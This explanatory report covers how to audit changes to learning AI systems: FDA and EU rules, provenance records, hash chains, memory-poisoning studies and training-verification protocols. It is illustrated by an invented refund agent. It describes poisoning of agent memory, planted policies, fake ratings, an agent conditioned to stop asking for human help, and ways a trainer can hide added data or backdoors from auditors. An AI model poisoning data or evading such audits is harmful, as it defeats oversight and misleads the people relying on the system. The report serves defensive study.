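Most manufacturers have not used predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices it identified as authorised by FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a plan (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies evidently counted different sets of devices.

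The public can't always see what a plan permits. Dabek and colleagues found that a list of modifications was public for 90% of the plans and a protocol for 83% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Without the protocol, an outside auditor cannot apply the second test.

FDA's guidance covers devices that update their own models automatically and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those updates, but there seems to be no clear public example of an authorised device that keeps learning on its own. Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed devices as "generally locked", meaning the model stays fixed until the manufacturer releases a controlled update. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorised AI devices in June 2026 and found no sign that any of them used generative AI.

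Experience with these plans therefore comes from occasional, supervised updates. Cursor's retraining every five hours is a much harder case because people could not examine every version. A company working at that pace would have to write limits that software can check.

### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it, to show that it meets the Act's requirements on accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Article 3(23) defines a later change as a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, and under recital 128 the modified system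 counts as a new one.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This looks much like FDA's plan, but sources disagree about how close the two are. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* treats change control plans as something the AI Act already allows, and discusses a proposal to add them to EU medical device law. Afdideh and colleagues say that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent to FDA's plan. Both positions are defensible, since the Act grants the exemption without setting out a procedure for it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes has to be.

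The EU definition is more lenient toward harmless unplanned changes than FDA's first test. An unplanned correction to an address affects neither compliance nor purpose, so it is not a substantial modification. Because the definition contains nothing about authority or intent, a literal reading would also cover an intruder's edit that made a recruitment system less accurate. Article 25 would then make the intruder the new provider, with a duty to have the system assessed, though nobody would apply the law that way. The category exists to decide when a product needs a new assessment, so an auditor who finds a substantial modification still has to work out whether it was an upgrade, a fault or an attack.

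Two other articles are more relevant to the auditor's problem. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a substantial modification. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum would cover the refund agent's 90 days, but not an attacker who waited a year. Signing the logs would make later edits detectable, but the Act does not require it.

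Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The refund agent's notes of five-star refunds create such a loop. The article also requires protection against people who manipulate training data or pre-trained components. A provider must therefore deal with the harmful loop whether or not an attacker started it.

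None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Article 96 of the EU AI Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. It sets no deadline for them, though it does set one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law. As of June 2026, the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but had not yet published those on substantial modification.

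### Gaps in the European definition

That June, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, set out what the missing guidelines should settle. Its *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants. The human resources department might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, or change the scoring weights through a menu the vendor supplied. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one. These changes are all routine, and each could affect who gets an interview, but under the Act's present text it is unclear which would be substantial.

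In another example, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and pass the score to other systems. One of these monitors patients on the ward and uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms. Following a declared plan, the first system's provider recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the ward system may miss patients it would have caught before. An auditor who looked only at the ward system's configuration would find no change, because the explanation is in another company's change plan. CERRE notes that the Act contains little on how companies along the chain should tell each other about modifications.

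Changes to general-purpose systems are even harder to judge, because these systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare with. An agent may also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. The Commission has a separate test for general-purpose models, and *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes it from the viewpoint of companies that build on them. As a rough guide, a company that modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties if it uses at least a third of the computing power used in the original training. In the paper's cases, companies that only changed prompts or added document search did not regard themselves as providers of the model. A computing threshold may be sensible for allocating paperwork, but it is a poor measure of security risk, since the planted refund policy took no training.

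CERRE wants the guidelines to include criteria for when a change affects compliance, with examples of changes that do and changes that don't. It also proposes sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system (including prompts and tools), the safeguards, or the organisation that oversees them. An auditor could use these categories to check that a plan has left nothing out.

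CERRE's most useful idea for detecting slow tampering is a backstop, a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. CERRE only suggests considering this, and warns about the extra work. Its general advice is to keep routine updates outside the regime so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. Exempting routine updates is reasonable if the backstop is in place. Without it, a provider could declare its permitted changes so broadly that almost no later change would need review, and CERRE itself notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to be.

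### A plan for the refund agent

Neither regime applies to the invented refund agent, which is not a medical device and does not do work on the AI Act's high-risk list. The retailer could still borrow the method. A short plan might look like this:

| Part | Permitted change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor's upgrade to a named version | The retailer changes nothing else on the same day |
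| System prompt | Edits to wording by two named employees | The refund rules stay as they are |
| Persistent memory | Notes that the agent saves after conversations | One note per conversation |
| Policy documents | Additions and edits by the policy team | Each has a named owner and a second approver |
| Tools and settings | Updates to the order-lookup tool | Refunds above 200 dollars always need a person's approval |

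The protocol needs a test with a numerical target. Suppose the policy team has judged a few thousand old refund requests. For each test, staff draw 400 that do not qualify and 100 that do, and run the agent on them with its current memory and documents. In its first week the agent paid 8 of the 400, or 2%. The plan allows up to 16, or 4%, and requires the agent to pay at least 90 of the 100 valid claims. Staff run the test after each change and also once a week, because the agent's memory keeps growing. They compare every result with the plan's limits, not with last month's result.

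If the agent's true rate of wrong payments is still 2%, it will exceed the limit of 16 by chance about 3 times in 1,000. If the true rate has risen to 5%, it will pass about one time in five, but it is unlikely to pass several weeks in a row.

The impact assessment should cover combinations, such as an upgraded model and a document planted before the upgrade, so staff test the agent with its real documents in place.

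This plan would have helped explain the rise from 10 refunds in 100 to 30. If a bad batch of kettles had caused it, the agent would still pass the test on the 400 old requests, because those requests have not changed. If the agent had become more generous, it would approve roughly 80 or more of them and fail. The planted policy document violates the plan even before it affects a refund, because the document has no owner. A database error that saves every note ten times also violates the plan.

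The shop manager's correction of the returns address also falls outside the plan, so the auditor has to spend time on it. The retailer can limit that time by giving unplanned changes a quick route to approval. It should not widen the plan to cover anything that looks harmless, because an attacker would try to make their edits look harmless too.

The fifty false accounts are a bigger problem, because the agent saves one note per conversation, as the plan permits. If the accounts stop when the rate of wrong payments reaches 4%, the agent will usually pass the test. For a retailer with 1,000 invalid requests a week and an average refund of 60 dollars, the extra two percentage points cost 1,200 dollars a week.

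A tighter limit would reduce that loss but cause more false alarms. With a limit of 12 in 400, an unchanged agent would fail about 6% of weekly tests, or about three a year. With a limit of 16, it would fail about once every five or six years.

Even the 1,200-dollar ceiling holds only if the old requests resemble the attacker's. The false accounts could teach the agent to pay anyone who mentions a certain phrase. No old request contains the phrase, so the agent would still pay about 8 of the 400 and pass the weekly check. As a second check, the retailer's staff would need to compare a random sample of the refunds the agent has actually paid with the order records.

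## Records of prompts, memories and feedback

The retailer's plan lists the changes it permits. To check a change against the plan, the auditor needs to know what changed, when, and who or what changed it. For weights, the auditor needs a training transcript (the saved checkpoints, data order and settings of a training run). Prompts, tools, memories and ratings need their own records, which someone has to make as the changes happen.

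### Snapshots of prompts and tools

The system prompt, tool descriptions and settings are mostly short text files, so the retailer can keep a full copy of every version. It stores each copy with a digest, a short code computed from the file that will almost certainly change if even one character does. The employee who approves the version signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. On day 90 the auditor computes the digest of the live file. If it differs from the last signed one, comparing the two texts will show which words changed.

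Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar checks for weights. They worry that an attacker could train a poisoned model elsewhere and replace the real one with it, so they want developers to sign each checkpoint and verify it at every stage.

Tools that a supplier runs are harder to record. The retailer can sign the description it received, but the supplier can still change the code behind it. Saving the tool's answers to a few test orders also helps. If the tool later returned prices in dollars where the agent expects cents, its answers to the same orders would no longer match the saved ones.

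### A hash chain with four entries

An insider who holds a signing key could still delete one version and sign a backdated replacement. Nagaraj's proposed hash chain makes this easier to detect because each entry depends on the one before it.

Real chains use a function such as SHA-256, which nobody can work out quickly by hand. A toy version is enough to show the principle. Add up the letters of the entry by their place in the alphabet (a is 1, z is 26), add three times the previous digest, and keep the last three figures. The refund agent's log might then look like this:

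| Entry | Text | Sum of letters | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt set by Mara | 202 | 000 | 202 |
| 2 | Note saved by agent | 179 | 202 | 785 |
| 3 | Policy added by guest | 197 | 785 | 552 |
| 4 | Model upgraded by vendor | 230 | 552 | 886 |

For entry 3, three times 785 plus 197 is 2,552, so the digest is 552.

Suppose an intruder changes "guest" to "Mara" in entry 3. The letters now add up to 158, so the auditor computes a digest of 513 where the entry gives 552, and verification fails. If the intruder also changes that digest to 513, verification fails at entry 4, which still gives 552 as the previous digest. The intruder can then rewrite entry 4 with a previous digest of 513 and a new digest of 769, which makes the whole chain consistent. Only someone who had already recorded entry 4's original digest, 886, can tell that the chain is false. This is why Nagaraj's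 outside validator needs to receive the latest digest regularly.

With the toy function, different texts with the same digest are easy to find, a weakness that SHA-256 is designed to avoid. For example, "Policy added by Judith" also has the digest 552, because the letters of "Judith" and "guest" both add up to 72. Nobody is known to have found two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

Even a perfect chain proves only that the entries are in their original order and that nobody has altered them since. If the guest had logged in with Mara's password, entry 3 would have named Mara from the start and every check would pass. If the guest had copied the document into the folder by a route that writes no log entry, the chain would have three entries and would also pass. The auditor can catch the second case by comparing the documents in the folder with the log, but needs other evidence to catch the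 first, such as Mara's own account of that day.

### Where a memory came from

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a format for memory entries that an auditor can trace. Each entry records its writer, a trust level, a time and a signature. It also holds digests of the original source and of the text in the model's context when it wrote the entry. Each entry lists its parents, the earlier entries it draws on, with an estimate of how strongly each one influenced it. With such records, the auditor of the refund agent could start from a wrong refund, find the note the agent retrieved for it, and follow that note's parents back to the planted policy.

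The list of parents is necessary because a signature identifies only the last writer. When the agent reads the planted policy and saves a note that cheap purchases need no proof of a defect, it signs the note with its own key, so the signature is genuine. Ouyang and Hou tested the options against three kinds of scripted attack, without a live language model. Signatures and a tamper-evident log stopped one kind, and adding the list of parents stopped all three.

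A live model was also tested on six banking tasks in a deliberately vulnerable setup. The attack succeeded on all six both with no defence and with signatures alone, but on none with the full system. In the ordinary setup, it succeeded on only one of the six even without a defence, so these tests are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how often agents need it.

The estimates of influence are a weak point. The system marks a new entry as untrusted if an untrusted parent influenced it by more than a set threshold, but influence can appear to fade as the agent rewrites its notes. In one test the estimate started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewrite, reaching 0.31 at the fourth link and 0.22 at the fifth. A threshold of 0.3 would catch the first four links and miss the fifth. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of no more than 0.10 in such a case, but one that low will probably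 also mark more legitimate notes as untrusted.

### Summaries that lose their source

Many agents don't record what each memory was derived from, and their summaries can present a stranger's text as the user's own wishes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to resume a certain workflow when it sets up monitoring. The agent's summary records this as the user's workflow. In a later session, the agent mistakes it for an established habit of the user and acts on it.

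Xu and colleagues had six open models write such summaries. On cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use banking, travel and office tools, between 95.8% and 100% of the summaries presented outside text as the user's history or something with similar authority. With one small model, the harmful action followed in only 8.3% of cases, although 99% of the summaries had lost the source of the outside text. An auditor therefore can't conclude from an agent's good behaviour that its memory is free of misattributed text.

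A filter that checked the finished summaries for signs of where their content came from did not change the attack success rate, because that information had already been lost. Asking the model to mention the source in its summary did not reliably stop the attacks either. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that harmful influence can survive rewording, so searching for the attacker's words may also fail.

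What worked was a separate source field that the platform fills in and the model can't edit. Xu and colleagues then limit the authority of each claim $q$ in a memory $m$ to that of the least trusted observation $o_i$ supporting it:

$$\operatorname{auth}(q,m)\preceq\min\{\operatorname{auth}(o_i): o_i\in\operatorname{supp}(q)\}$$

If the agent merges the real refund policy with the planted one, the claim that cheap purchases need no proof has only a guest's authority, because it comes only from the guest's document. Payments and other risky actions need a confirmation that the platform has recorded. When the labels were correct, no unauthorised risky action succeeded in the tests, and confirmed ones still worked.

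When 20% of the source labels were missing, the system still blocked the attacks, but only 81.4% of legitimate risky actions went through. When an attacker forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) similarly concludes that a trusted monitor must record each item's origin, because the agent's own summary can erase that information. The cross-session provenance labels in Ahad and colleagues' work on the Misattribution Gap also serve to preserve an item's origin.

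### Using origin to keep poison out

These records can help an auditor trace a change after it happened, and an agent can also use them to decide which memories to accept. In *Forget to Improve*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that run on small devices, such as the computers that control robot arms, and share what they learn with one another. Because storage is limited, the system scores each memory by subtracting its expected harm from its expected value and dividing the result by its size in bytes, then keeps the memories with the highest scores. The harm estimate includes a provenance term, which depends on whether the memory came from outside, from another agent or from the agent itself, how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it resembles an injected instruction.

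The researchers planted between two and fifteen poisoned memories and measured how often the attack worked on the attacker's chosen queries. Without the provenance term, it worked about 80% of the time. Adding the term reduced that to zero for every number of poisoned memories tested. Results were nearly the same across five random seeds on three models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. In a run with four poisoned memories, removing the term raised the success rate from 0 to 75% but barely changed task accuracy (60.4% against 60.5%).

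The defence was weaker when the attacker could forge a memory's origin. With fifteen poisoned memories falsely labelled as the agent's own, the attack succeeded up to 30% of the time. On real hardware connected by a wireless link, 2% to 3% of attacks succeeded even when the labels were accurate, compared with 62% to 64% when the system accepted other agents' memories unchecked.

The zero is also less general than it looks. Wu and colleagues explain that the term scored every planted memory below the admission threshold, partly because those memories read like instructions. The system admits genuine advice from another agent, which also comes from outside, because it doesn't look like an instruction. A plain false statement might be admitted for the same reason.

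Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested plain false statements on a different system, which he had helped to build. One was that the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number is 20. He added 360 of these statements to a standard memory test, where they made up 1.2% of the stored entries, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The system's content filter rejected none of them, because nothing in their wording showed that they were false.

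The system also ranked memories from untrusted channels lower, but at its normal setting this made no measurable difference. The penalty could offset an advantage of at most 0.175 in similarity to the query, and the false statements gained 0.32 by copying the query's wording. A heavier penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the true answers came through untrusted channels, the system stopped retrieving them and accuracy fell to 4%.

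This would be a serious problem for the refund agent. Customer messages are untrusted, but they are also the agent's main source of information about late parcels and faulty kettles. The retailer can label these messages so that an auditor can trace them later, but a rule to ignore all labelled messages would make the agent much less useful.

### Why a rating needs an author

Feedback is easy to overlook because a single rating contains so little information. Banerjee and Aarne describe a thumbs-up attack, in which users draw unwanted answers out of a model and then reward them with high ratings. They present the attack as a possibility and cite no incident. Neither step is suspicious alone, since models sometimes give bad answers and users often rate answers highly. An auditor therefore needs a record that links each rating to the answer and to the account that submitted the rating.

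Suppose the refund agent's log for one month contains 600 five-star ratings of refunds that broke the policy. An auditor would need account numbers to check whether the ratings came from 600 genuine customers. They might show that fifty accounts, all opened in the same week, gave 400 of the ratings. Staff could then set aside those 400 ratings and any notes derived from them, and rerun the weekly test on old requests. If wrong payments fell back to about 2%, the ratings would be the likely cause of the increase.

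The attacker could open 400 accounts and use each one once, which would leave no such cluster. The retailer can make this more expensive by accepting ratings only for paid orders. Fifty real customers who swapped tips on a forum might also produce a similar cluster without meaning to teach the agent anything.

### An Internet-Draft on behavioural provenance

*Cognitive Behavioral Provenance and Integrity (CBPI) for Autonomous AI Agents* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a standard format for records of this kind. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed the draft. Reilly published it on 26 July 2026, and it expires on 27 January 2027.

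Reilly borrows his terms from behaviour analysis, the study of how rewards and punishments shape behaviour. Each event record covers a situation, the agent's output and the consequence that followed. It stores digests of the situation and the output, and for the consequence it stores the size of the reward or punishment, the channel it came through and who gave it. It also includes the time, a sequence number and the digest of the previous record. A *conditioning authority*, someone entitled to reward or punish particular kinds of behaviour, signs each record. A separate signed *manifest* lists the authorities, what each may reward, the rules for doing so, and how much drift should raise an alarm.

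To verify an agent's history, a checker takes eight steps:

1. Check the manifest's signature and whether it was in force at the time.
2. Check that the first record refers to that manifest.
3. Recompute every digest and look for gaps in the sequence numbers.
4. Check every signature and whether the signer was entitled to reward that behaviour.
5. Check that each reward followed a rule declared in the manifest.
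6. Compare the actual pattern of rewards with the declared one.
7. Compare the chain with a digest stored outside it.
8. Measure how far the agent's behaviour has drifted.

Reilly treats a failure in the first four steps as a reason to distrust the whole chain, and a failure in the last four as a finding about the agent's behaviour that leaves the chain valid. The latter is sensible for steps 5, 6 and 8, since a log can accurately record an unauthorised reward, but it seems to be a mistake for step 7. In the toy example, only the comparison with the outside digest of 886 exposed the rewritten chain, so an auditor should treat a mismatch there as a sign of tampering with the log.

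Step 8 uses a drift index:

$$\mathrm{BDI}=\sum_i w_i\, d\big(m_i^{\text{current}},\, m_i^{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

For each kind of behaviour $i$, $m_i$ is a set of measurements such as how often and how quickly the agent does it, $d$ is the difference from the baseline on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is a weight. The weights add up to 1. Reilly advises giving rare but important behaviours more weight than they would get based on frequency alone.

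Suppose the refund agent's refunds have drifted by 0.2, its document searches by 0.1, and its requests for help from a person by 0.6. With weights based on frequency, such as 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, the index is about 0.18. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it is 0.38. If the retailer had set the alarm at 0.3, only the second set of weights would trigger it and alert the retailer that the agent had nearly stopped asking for help.

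The index cannot show why the behaviour changed, so Reilly has the auditor sort the rewards and punishments by type and by giver, and see which group changed along with the behaviour. In his example, an agent received 41 punishments and 3 rewards in one week for referring matters to a person. Each punishment might be defensible, but together they could teach the agent to stop referring anything. The auditor would also want to know whether one impatient supervisor gave all 41.

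The format suits ratings from employees better than ratings from the public. Customers don't hold signing keys, so the retailer would probably declare its own rating form as the authority and sign on their behalf. The fifty false accounts would then produce valid records, and the auditor would still have to compare the accounts listed in the giver field.

No one seems to have tested the draft independently. The only public implementation appears to be Reilly's own, described in *Project Atlas* (2026). Its software agents check once a minute whether eight of his web services are reachable and unchanged, so it tests the record-keeping but not whether the records can explain how a learning model changed.

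Its drift index combines response times and failures over the last 20 checks. The index could easily miss a change that takes longer than 20 minutes, even though Reilly's first draft warns that a moving baseline misses slow shaping. The chains also restart whenever he redeploys the program. Reilly acknowledges that they provide "tamper evidence, not tamper resistance", because anyone who can write to the program can rewrite them.

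Reilly's format has competitors. *Verifiable ACRs*, an Internet-Draft from February 2026, addresses whether an agent's recorded output faithfully represents what the agent did. For now, the retailer could use Reilly's list of fields as a checklist without adopting the rest of his format.

### Privacy and storage

These records contain customers' conversations and the judgements of named people. Reilly requires the chain to hold only digests, with any text kept separately under its own access rules and deletion dates. The retailer can then delete a conversation without breaking the chain, because later entries depend on the digest, not the text. The auditor will still know that a conversation took place but can no longer read it. Digests of very short texts give little protection, since anyone can compute the digest of "five stars" and look for a match.

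Reilly also suggests recording roles instead of individuals where possible. But if the retailer recorded every rating as coming from "customer", the records would not show the fifty accounts. Giving each account a fixed pseudonym would preserve the pattern without revealing names. Access to the records also needs limits for security, because an attacker who can read which rewards changed the agent will know how to change it again.

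Storage is a smaller problem for an agent of this size. With 1,000 conversations a day and three one-kilobyte records per conversation, the retailer would collect 270 megabytes in 90 days. If it also kept everything the agent read, at perhaps 100 kilobytes per conversation, the total would be about 9 gigabytes. The checks are also fast. Ouyang and Hou measured less than a millisecond for each memory operation.

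Agents that receive feedback many times a second would produce far more records. For these agents, Reilly allows one chain entry to represent many feedback events, with a count and a single digest computed from all of them. The entry must not offset rewards against punishments. The original events must also remain available, so grouping them shortens the chain but saves little storage.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder, because early deletion protects privacy but slow attacks may take months to show. If the retailer deleted its records after 60 days, the entry for a policy document planted on day 14 would be gone by day 74. An auditor who arrived on day 90 would find the document but could not trace who had added it.

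## Re-running training to check a change in the weights

Suppose the retailer stops renting its model and pays a contractor to train an open model further each month on the agent's conversations. The contractor signs a digest of the new weights, and the retailer checks the file against it before use. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a test of this kind of check in which researchers altered six blocks of a model's weights, and a signed list of digests identified exactly those six. But the check cannot detect a file that was already malicious when it was signed.

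A matching digest shows that the retailer has the file the contractor signed, but not how the contractor made it. The digest changes every month whether the contractor trained on the agreed conversations, skipped half of them to save money, or added 500 invented ones. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to check the training itself, most directly by repeating it.

### From hash trees to proof-of-learning

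*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposes a way to check weights by re-running training. If the starting weights, the data, their order and the procedure are fixed, training always gives the same result. The trainer therefore records these items in a hash tree, in which each digest covers the digests below it, and signs the top digest. An auditor can later repeat the training and check whether it produces the delivered weights.

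Repeating all the training takes as much computation as the original run, so Berghoff also described a partial check. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, and the auditor chooses some of the segments between them to repeat. The auditor can use the tree to confirm that a segment belongs to the signed record without seeing the rest, so the trainer has to disclose only part of the data.

Berghoff also found a weakness in the partial check. A trainer can hide a long stretch of training on poisoned data in a seemingly ordinary segment by lying about how many steps it contained. Auditors could favour segments in which the weights changed unusually far, but the trainer could falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change over several segments.

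Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a similar record to settle who trained a model. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier reruns part of the logged training and compares the results. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers showed that an adversary can forge a log that passes verification with less work than honest training takes. One method is to choose starting weights close to the finished model and present them as random. Another is to design or reorder the training data so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction.

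Proof-of-learning was meant to stop only forgers who use less computing power than honest training would take. That limit is reasonable in a dispute over ownership, where a forger wants to avoid the work of training. An attacker who wants to hide a change might be willing to use more computing power.

### The proof-of-training-data protocol

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The trainer must convince an auditor that particular data produced the weights, and the check should hold against any attacker with a feasible amount of computing power. They offer practical tests but do not claim to have proved them secure.

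The trainer first commits to the data by computing a digest of every item, combining the digests with a random number, and hashing the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the trainer later changes a single character in one item, the seed and the whole order change. The trainer therefore can't design an item to push the weights in a chosen direction, because nobody knows in advance what the weights will be when training reaches that item.

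The retailer's contractor starts from an existing model, so only the order of the training data can depend on the seed. For training that continues in batches, Choi and colleagues suggest a new seed for each batch. Each batch must be large enough that the trainer cannot try different orders until they find a convenient one.

The auditor then flags any segment with a sudden jump in either of two measures. The loss on held-out data, which measures the model's errors on items that the trainer did not use, should change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints should be similar to the distance in nearby segments.

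The auditor next tests whether the trainer used the claimed data. Choi and colleagues found that for a while after training on a piece of text, a language model fits it better than other text. They measure this as the average loss on held-out items minus the loss on the trained item. If the trainer used an item in a segment, this number should rise between the checkpoint before that segment and the one after it. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the items.

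The same measurements give an upper limit on how much data the trainer left out. The auditor sets a threshold so that 10% of held-out items have a rise below it. Items that the trainer used should rarely have a rise that low. Items that the trainer skipped should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should be below the threshold. If 4% of all the claimed items are below it, the trainer can have skipped at most about 40% of the segment.

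Finally, the auditor repeats the flagged segments and some others chosen at random. The random ones are needed because a trainer who added secret data to every segment would raise all the distances together and leave no outlier. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the reported weights before and after segment $i$, and $\hat W_i$ the weights that the auditor gets by repeating it. The segment passes if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i-W_i\rVert_2}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert_2+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert_2\right)}<\epsilon$$

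The double bars stand for distance. The numerator is the distance between the two results, and the denominator is the average distance that training moved the weights. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the reproduction error is 0.05. Honest runs also differ slightly, so the auditor can repeat honest training several times and choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ that honest runs will nearly always meet.

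Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. This covers measuring the loss on four samples, each 1% of the training data, which takes a third as much compute as training on them. It does not include repeating segments of the training, so an auditor who repeats 10 of 100 segments uses about another 10%.

### Attacks that the protocol catches and misses

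Choi and colleagues simulated attacks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (individual weights). They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of text) in 18 segments. They also tested published Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Attack | What the trainer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide data used in the second | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints do not fit the earlier data |
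| Interpolation | Fills that jump with invented checkpoints, made by averaging | The invented checkpoints do not fit the data they supposedly came from |
| Subtraction | Leaves out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The upper limit on missing data rises |
| Addition | Adds 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | The weights move too far, and repeating the segment gives a different result |

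Data addition is the most relevant attack for an auditor looking for tampering, and the hardest to catch. The test for claimed data showed nothing unusual, because an auditor cannot test for items that the trainer never mentioned. Only re-running the training and measuring the distance between checkpoints revealed the extra data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection.

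They therefore do not claim to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Small direct edits to the weights can also pass the check. A trainer might disguise a large change by using a lower learning rate (the size of each update) than reported. Combinations of attacks remain untested.

The protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, or to online learning in which data arrive only during training, because the trainer cannot commit to data that do not exist yet. This is a serious gap for systems that learn while deployed, and it seems to affect Cursor's reward-based retraining on live use. The protocol is easier to apply to the contractor's monthly batches, because the conversations are complete before training starts.

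### How many segments to repeat

If a record has $N$ segments, $k$ of them false, and the auditor repeats $s$ at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections that miss every false segment. With 100 segments and 10 repeats, a single false segment has a 10% chance of discovery. If five are false, the chance that the auditor misses them all is

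$$\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{89}{99}\times\frac{88}{98}\times\frac{87}{97}\times\frac{86}{96}\approx 0.58$$

so the auditor catches at least one about 42% of the time. To raise that to 90%, the auditor has to repeat 37 segments. To catch a single false segment with the same confidence takes 90 repeats, which is nearly the whole run.

Longer training records do not help detect tampering if the auditor re-runs a smaller share of the segments. In Berghoff's example, the auditor re-runs 50 of 2,500 segments, and an attacker who has falsified five has about a 90% chance of going unnoticed.

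An auditor is more likely to catch an attacker who has to cheat repeatedly. If the auditor repeats 10 of 100 segments every month, a contractor who falsifies one segment in each of twelve months has a 72% chance of being caught. But an attacker may need to cheat only once. The altered weights become the starting point for the next segment, and the attacker can run every later segment honestly. Repeating one of those later segments will confirm that it was run correctly, even though the model still contains the earlier change.

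The contractor must not know in advance which segments the auditor will choose. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the trainer seals the whole record, and random numbers that a public service publishes afterwards determine the sample. The prototype used locally generated random numbers instead.

They also tested whether the trainer's reports could help an auditor choose which steps to check. Their software ranks steps by how much the loss changed and how large the update was, and takes most of its sample from the top 15%. In three runs of 200 steps on a model with 7 billion parameters, they secretly quadrupled the learning rate at five steps per run. The top 15% contained 9 of the 15 altered steps, so 19 targeted checks gave the same 90% chance of checking at least one altered step as 74 random checks. When they skipped updates instead, the top 15% contained only 1 of the 15 altered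 steps, and targeting needed more checks than random choice in two of the three runs.

The trainer writes these reports, so a dishonest trainer can also smooth them. When Xia and colleagues simulated this, none of the altered steps ranked in the top 15%, and targeted checking needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random checking. An auditor who uses such a ranking should still choose a good share of the checks at random.

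### Honest differences between machines

Two computers can run the same training without tampering and get slightly different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them and different chips add them in different orders. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for these differences, but it also lets an attacker make small changes in every segment, which accumulate over the training run.

Xia and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance by forcing every operation to run in a fixed order. They tested LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software. The method also slows training, adding 13% to 50% to the training time for the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the length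 of the texts.

One complete trial used a run of 100 steps that included a false loss report, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update, all planted deliberately. The auditor drew ten steps at random, confirmed the first seven, and rejected the eighth because the trainer had reported an update of zero where the repeated training gave 0.085. By then it had repeated 34 steps, because each check has to start from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training, so checking a tenth of the steps can take much more than a tenth of the training time.

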